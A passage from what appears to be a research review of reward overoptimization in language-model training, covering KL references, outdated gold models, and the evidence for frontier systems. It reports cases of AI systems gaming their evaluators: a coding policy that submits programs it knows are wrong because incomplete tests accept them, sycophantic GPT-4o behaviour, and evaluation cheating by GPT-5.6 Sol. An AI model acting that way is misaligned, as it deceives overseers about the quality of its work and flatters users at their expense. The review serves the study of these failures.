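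Changing the zero point can also change the training itself, because the KL penalty needs a reference too. In the off-policy study, the team moved the penalty's reference to the latest policy at each retraining. They also tried this change alone, with the original reward model still in place. The results are for summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter policy, scored by an 8-billion-parameter gold model:

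| Method | Gold score | Win rate against the dataset's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −8.62 | 59.6% |
| Moving the penalty's reference only | −7.71 | 67.5% |
| Moving it and retraining, three rounds | −7.28 | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement in gold score came without retraining the reward model. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. These are single runs, so the exact share is uncertain. The retraining was also very mild, because the team flattened the weights so strongly that a pair of outputs a million times as probable as before would get less than 2% more weight. Any study that both retrains the proxy and moves the penalty's reference needs a control run without retraining.

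Nie and colleagues used a continuously moving reference, an average of the initial and later checkpoints weighted toward recent ones. This may suit a product that changes every few weeks, but divergence from a moving average can't serve as the horizontal axis of an overoptimization curve. Researchers can use any reference for the penalty if they also report the divergence from the original policy.

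### When the gold model goes out of date

Retraining keeps the proxy's training data close to the policy's current outputs, but the gold model's training data does not change. By the fourth round, the gold model may be scoring outputs that differ from anything in its training data.

Meta's records give a rough idea of how quickly a frozen reward model can age. Nie and colleagues tested preference models from four dates on comparisons from the same four dates. The figures are accuracies for existing conversations in which annotators judged the last reply:

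| Latest training data | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right on 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Guessing would give 50% on either set. On live conversations with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Models that also learned from newer data did well on both new and old comparisons.

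Policy drift is probably not the only cause. The users, prompts and product features also changed. Accuracy fell within a month and then stayed level, which looks more like differences between batches than steady drift. A gold model trained on broader data might also lose accuracy more slowly. Still, a reward model that matches human judgments in one round can be close to useless in a later one, and a gold-model study has no human labels to detect this.

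### Relabelling with the same gold model

In a single-round study, the proxy learns the gold model's errors only on the reference policy's outputs, so gold scores can still reveal some of the proxy's mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. In an iterated study, the gold model also labels the new outputs, so the proxy learns the gold model's errors on those too, and gold scores become much less able to reveal the proxy's mistakes there.

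Suppose the gold model gives high scores to flattering openings, which people find irritating, and the policy learns to produce them. If human raters labeled the next round, they would score these answers low, and the new proxy would learn to avoid them. When the gold model supplies the labels, it scores them high again, so each retraining repeats the error and more labels reinforce it.

The measured gap can therefore shrink while the real one doesn't. In this invented example, retraining halves the proxy–gold gap each round, but the gold model overrates the policy's outputs by another 0.2 points each time:

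| Round | Proxy–gold gap | Gold model's overrating | Proxy's total overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The measured improvement would be eightfold, even though the proxy's real error had hardly changed. The narrowing gap in the iterated RLHF study is consistent with both this pattern and real progress.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for outputs that a reward model scores highly but that seem unlike its training data. It pairs each one with an ordinary good answer and labels the ordinary answer as better. The team added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. The method avoids repeating a gold model's preferences, but it assumes that strange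 outputs are bad, and a different search might still find weaknesses.

Evidence from users can reveal errors that reward-model scores don't. For version 12 of Meta's chat model, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long randomized test, the new version reduced average activity among people who used it by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far, even though they had retrained the reward model in every round. They decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65% from then on. Activity is an imperfect measure of what people want, since a chatbot can hold their attention without helping them, but it doesn't come from the model that supplied the training labels.

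Iterated gold-model studies could add a similar check by having people compare each round's chosen policy with the original one. Detecting a 60% preference in each of four rounds would take fewer than 800 human judgments in total. If people's preference for the new policy stops growing while the gold score continues to rise, the gold model has probably gone out of date.

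## What the studies can show about frontier systems

To apply results from small overoptimization studies to a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, a developer has to rely on some or all of these premises:

1. The gold score tracks the human objective.
2. A given distance from the reference policy means the same thing in both systems.
3. The measured trends continue at larger sizes.
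4. The same mechanism makes quality fall.
5. The frontier system's training resembles the experiment's.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. A claim that a particular KL divergence is safe depends on all five. A warning that overoptimization could happen at the frontier depends on fewer, because it can be correct even if the curves show the peak in the wrong place.

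### Does the gold score track the human objective?

Gold scores are most believable when a separate measure falls at the same time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. A language model, the verifier, set the reward by deciding which of a rubric's weighted criteria each answer met. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the reward according to a panel of three frontier models levelled off. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

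In the same study, with a more accurate verifier, judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics omitted important ways an answer can fail. The judges without the rubric were also models, so people might not share their preference.

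### Does distance mean the same thing?

Gao and colleagues compared two policies and found that their peaks were nearly equal, which is the best evidence that a developer could reuse a value from one system in another.

The evidence covers only one method and one way of producing the reward data. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, and Aouad and colleagues argue that the right KL budget also grows with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A budget that suits a proxy trained on 30,000 comparisons could be too loose for one trained on 3,000 and too strict for one trained on 3 million.

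Divergence from the reference policy also grows with task length. If each reply diverges by 10 nats, an agent task with 50 replies diverges by 500 nats. Limiting the whole task to 10 nats would allow 0.2 nats per reply if the change were spread evenly, but all 10 nats could also come from a change to one decision, which might be the one that matters.

### Do the trends continue?

The main evidence for this premise is the smooth 2022 trend with proxy size and the successful best-of-n prediction. Mahmoud and colleagues add some evidence on policy size. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

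A policy with a trillion parameters would be about 30 times larger than the largest of these policies. Using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier also limits what the comparison can show. If a 7-billion-parameter policy can exploit most of the verifier's weaknesses, larger policies have few left to exploit. A stricter verifier might have weaknesses that only a large policy can exploit, and results would then differ across the three sizes.

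### Does the same mechanism make quality fall?

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using a 2018 classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favors the proxy's random errors along with real quality | Rises more slowly than proxy reward |
| Causal | The proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | Much the same as regressional |
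| Extremal | Outputs leave the range where the proxy learned to score | Falls |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | Unknown |

The first three kinds don't require the policy to understand its evaluator. Any process that strongly optimizes an imperfect score can cause them, so there is little reason to expect them to disappear in larger systems. If they remain the main causes of decline, curves from small models could still be useful for frontier systems.

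Gao and colleagues warn that the adversarial kind could break their trends, perhaps abruptly. This is plausible partly because their coefficient β describes damage that builds up gradually as the policy drifts from familiar outputs, and a policy that can work out what its evaluator misses doesn't need to drift. If the reference policy uses some exploit in 1% of its answers, raising that to 65% while changing nothing else takes only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence, less than best-of-30 uses. Quality could then collapse at a distance where the small studies found steady improvement.

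### An experiment on predicting the evaluator

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied how a policy might acquire this ability. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses, and the gold standard was a complete suite. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy suite but under 10% on the complete one.

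PRIME, the acronym in the paper's title, covers three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and identifying how a wrong solution could be accepted. The team measured these by showing each saved version of the model the same tasks and solutions and asking it about each ability separately. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Human annotators checked a sample of the resulting labels and agreed with 92% of them.

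The abilities appeared in order, well before frequent hacking:

| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging correctness passes the team's threshold |
| 47 | Predicting the proxy passes it |
| About 100 | Pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 49% |
| 103 | Identifying exploits passes the threshold |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins, at 25% of solutions |
| End of training | Pass rate is 86% on proxy tests and 12% on complete tests, with about 65% hacks |

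A plot of the complete-test results would look like an ordinary overoptimization curve. A developer therefore can't tell from the shape of a gold curve whether the policy drifted into the proxy's errors or learned to look for them.

The combined PRIME score, the share of known hacks on which the model clearly showed all three abilities, also helped to forecast hacking that current behavior alone would not have revealed. Among model versions that hacked in under 5% of their solutions, those with low scores had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had reached 37%.

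The team then copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When only one of the three weaknesses remained, 85–91% of hacks used it. When the reward came from the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps the team restored the original proxy, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps the first time.

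This could mean that the policy had retained what it had learned about the proxy and stopped using it. A simpler possibility is that a policy that still hacks 3% of the time gives reinforcement learning examples to reward immediately, whereas the original model had to discover the exploits. Either way, training with a good evaluator did not return the policy to its original state.

### Is this deliberate manipulation?

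The share of known hacks in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the solution was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it, and then submitted it.

Beigi and colleagues also found patterns in the model's activations associated with the three abilities. Removing these patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator (61% to 59%). However, it also reduced the number of partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so the intervention affected more than hacking.

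The questions behind the PRIME score provide weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation. Each question tells the model that a limited evaluator might accept a wrong solution, then asks how that could happen. A good answer shows that the model can reason about the evaluator when prompted, but not that it does so while writing a program. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest PRIME score in the comparison of model families, at 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

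It is also unclear how far the result extends to learned reward models. A programmer could describe the few definite gaps in a test suite in a sentence, but a reward model's errors may be scattered across thousands of small associations, and a policy could exploit them without being able to predict or explain any of them.

### The reported size threshold

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with smaller models and describe the pattern as threshold-like:

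| Model size | PRIME score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The result matters for the older studies because Gao and colleagues' main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. A study limited to policies of that size could miss most of this kind of failure.

The existence of a threshold is less certain. The three hack rates lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. A line through the first two predicts 66% at 14 billion parameters, and the measured rate was 65%. A steady rise with size therefore fits the data as well as a sudden change somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters does.

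The comparison may also mix the effect of size with that of instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.62 matches the paper's score for the version without instruction tuning. The tuned version scored 0.74, close to the 0.78 of the 14-billion-parameter model, which was tuned in the main experiment. If the sweep compares an untuned model with a tuned one, tuning could explain much of the difference in PRIME score between the two sizes. The experimental setup also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but the paper reports no result for it.

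The difference between the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter policies is large enough to remain despite these doubts. At least for coding tasks with discoverable weaknesses, very small policies are a poor guide to what larger ones will do.

### Is the training similar enough?

Different kinds of reward plausibly fail in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as the gold reward plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. The same equation could describe a learned reward model. Experiments with rubrics also produce the familiar overoptimization curve, as in both runs of *Rubric Dropout*. Wahi goes further, treating training a policy, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts as alternative ways to exploit the same proxy errors.

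Even with a shared cause, the numbers from the 2022 experiment may not hold for frontier systems, because current training can differ from that experiment in almost every part. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards from answer keys, program tests, learned reward models, rubrics, model judges and the observable results of an agent's actions. Training systems often combine several of these signals, while most overoptimization studies use one proxy and score one reply at a time.

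In an agent task, an early action changes which later actions are possible, and the policy sees only part of its environment. If a run ends with an undeserved reward, training may reinforce many of the actions that led to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* separates exploits of surface features, such as length, from exploits of the environment, such as an agent rewriting the tests that determine its score. A study of single replies measures only the exploits that are possible through text alone.

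Combining rewards adds another variable that single-proxy curves leave out. Suppose a developer's main reward loses one point for each unit of flattery in an answer, while a reward based on user ratings gains two. If the user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, each unit of flattery changes the total by

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$$

Training discourages flattery if the weight w is below a third and encourages it if w is above a third. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.36 reverses this effect, even though neither evaluator has changed.

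It can even be hard to tell whether one of the combined evaluators has stopped working, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, demonstrate. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format. To check the format verifier, a developer measures how often it ranks a random successful answer above a random failed one. If a share q of the failed answers already have the right format, a perfect format verifier can only guess on those, so its result is

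$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

In an experiment with school mathematics problems, q rose from 16% to 96% as the policy learned the format, while the verifier's result fell from 92% to 51%, which made it look no better than chance. But the verifier still ranked successful answers above wrongly formatted ones 99.5% of the time. Its result fell because the policy had improved and there were almost no format errors left to detect. Retraining the verifier on the new outputs could make it worse, so Cieślak and Łubiński advise keeping examples of the failure that each verifier is supposed to catch.

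### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the change in weights in the flattery example, but OpenAI gives no weights or scores.

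Most of the tests before release had looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive results. A gold model that perfectly matched those users' choices would also have scored the new version well. Even real human preferences, when collected over a short time, can differ from what a developer wants for its users.

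The case is good evidence that optimizing imperfect rewards can harm a large system, but weaker evidence of overoptimization in the strict sense. Training may have gone too far towards a reasonable target, or the new mixture of rewards may have been a bad target from the start. Comparing saved checkpoints could show which happened. If an early checkpoint was better than both the starting model and the released one, training went too far. If sycophancy grew and quality fell from the start, the target was bad and stopping earlier would only have limited the damage. OpenAI's account contains no such comparison and no curve of quality against distance from the starting model.

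### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

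The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and it lies far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

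Counting every accepted solution as a success is like using a proxy score, and reviewing how the model reached each solution is like using a gold score. The difference between the two can be very large. But the figures describe one finished model on a set of test tasks. They don't include a training reward, a reference policy or intermediate checkpoints, so they can't be used to locate a peak in the gold score. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

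This evidence still matters for the premise about mechanism. Gao and colleagues could reasonably assume that their models couldn't manipulate an evaluator, but a developer can't assume that about a model that has done so in testing. It is still unknown how much such behavior changes a training curve.

OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

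### How well the evidence supports five claims

These grades are a judgment about the evidence as a whole. The middle column covers the kinds of models and tasks researchers have tested.

| Claim | Support in tested settings | Support at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization occurs | Strong | Moderate |
| Larger reward models resist it better | Moderate | Weak |
| One mitigation works better than another | Weak | Very weak |
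| Larger policies are no worse | Weak | Very weak |
| A given KL divergence is safe | Very weak | None |

**Overoptimization occurs.** Researchers have seen quality fall under several optimization methods and several kinds of reward, sometimes on a measure that wasn't used in training. The grade for frontier systems is lower because the GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol cases don't include measurements of quality over the course of a training run. A developer could raise it by publishing the proxy scores from one large run and asking people to compare the best checkpoint with the last one. A few hundred human judgments would be enough to reveal a clear decline.

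**Larger reward models resist overoptimization better.** Gao and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found this, although errors shared with the gold model could explain part of the benefit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria under the better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, and as much as 65% under GPT-4o-mini. But size is a poor substitute for accuracy. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 90.4%, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed only 61.9% of the time. To raise this claim's grade, a developer would need to train reward models of at least three sizes on the same comparisons, optimize the same policy against each, and have people judge the results before and after each peak.

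Findings that one mitigation works better than another are fragile, because the ranking can change with the size of the proxies or the choice of gold model. A convincing comparison would give each method the same amount of tuning, repeat each run several times, and publish the full curves with human judgments at a few points. Without the full curves, a method that only slows training can look like one that prevents overoptimization.

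Studies conflict on whether larger policies hack their evaluators more. Policy size made little difference in experiments by Gao et al. and Mahmoud et al., while Yao et al. found less hacking in larger models and Beigi et al. found more. The outcome probably depends on whether a particular evaluator makes good answers or exploits easier for a capable policy to find. A developer could provide much better evidence by training policies of different sizes, up to its largest, against the same evaluators. Some of those evaluators should have weaknesses that the smallest policies can't find, because otherwise the test can't detect an ability to find exploits that appears only in larger policies.

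No single limit on KL divergence can be called safe in general, because the divergence at which quality falls depends on the training method, the reward data and the length of the task. A developer could support a narrower claim about one training method, one reward model and one type of task by recording the KL divergence of every run and having people check quality. If 20 comparable runs stayed under a limit and quality did not decline, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The developer would have to start the count again after changing the reward model or moving to longer tasks.
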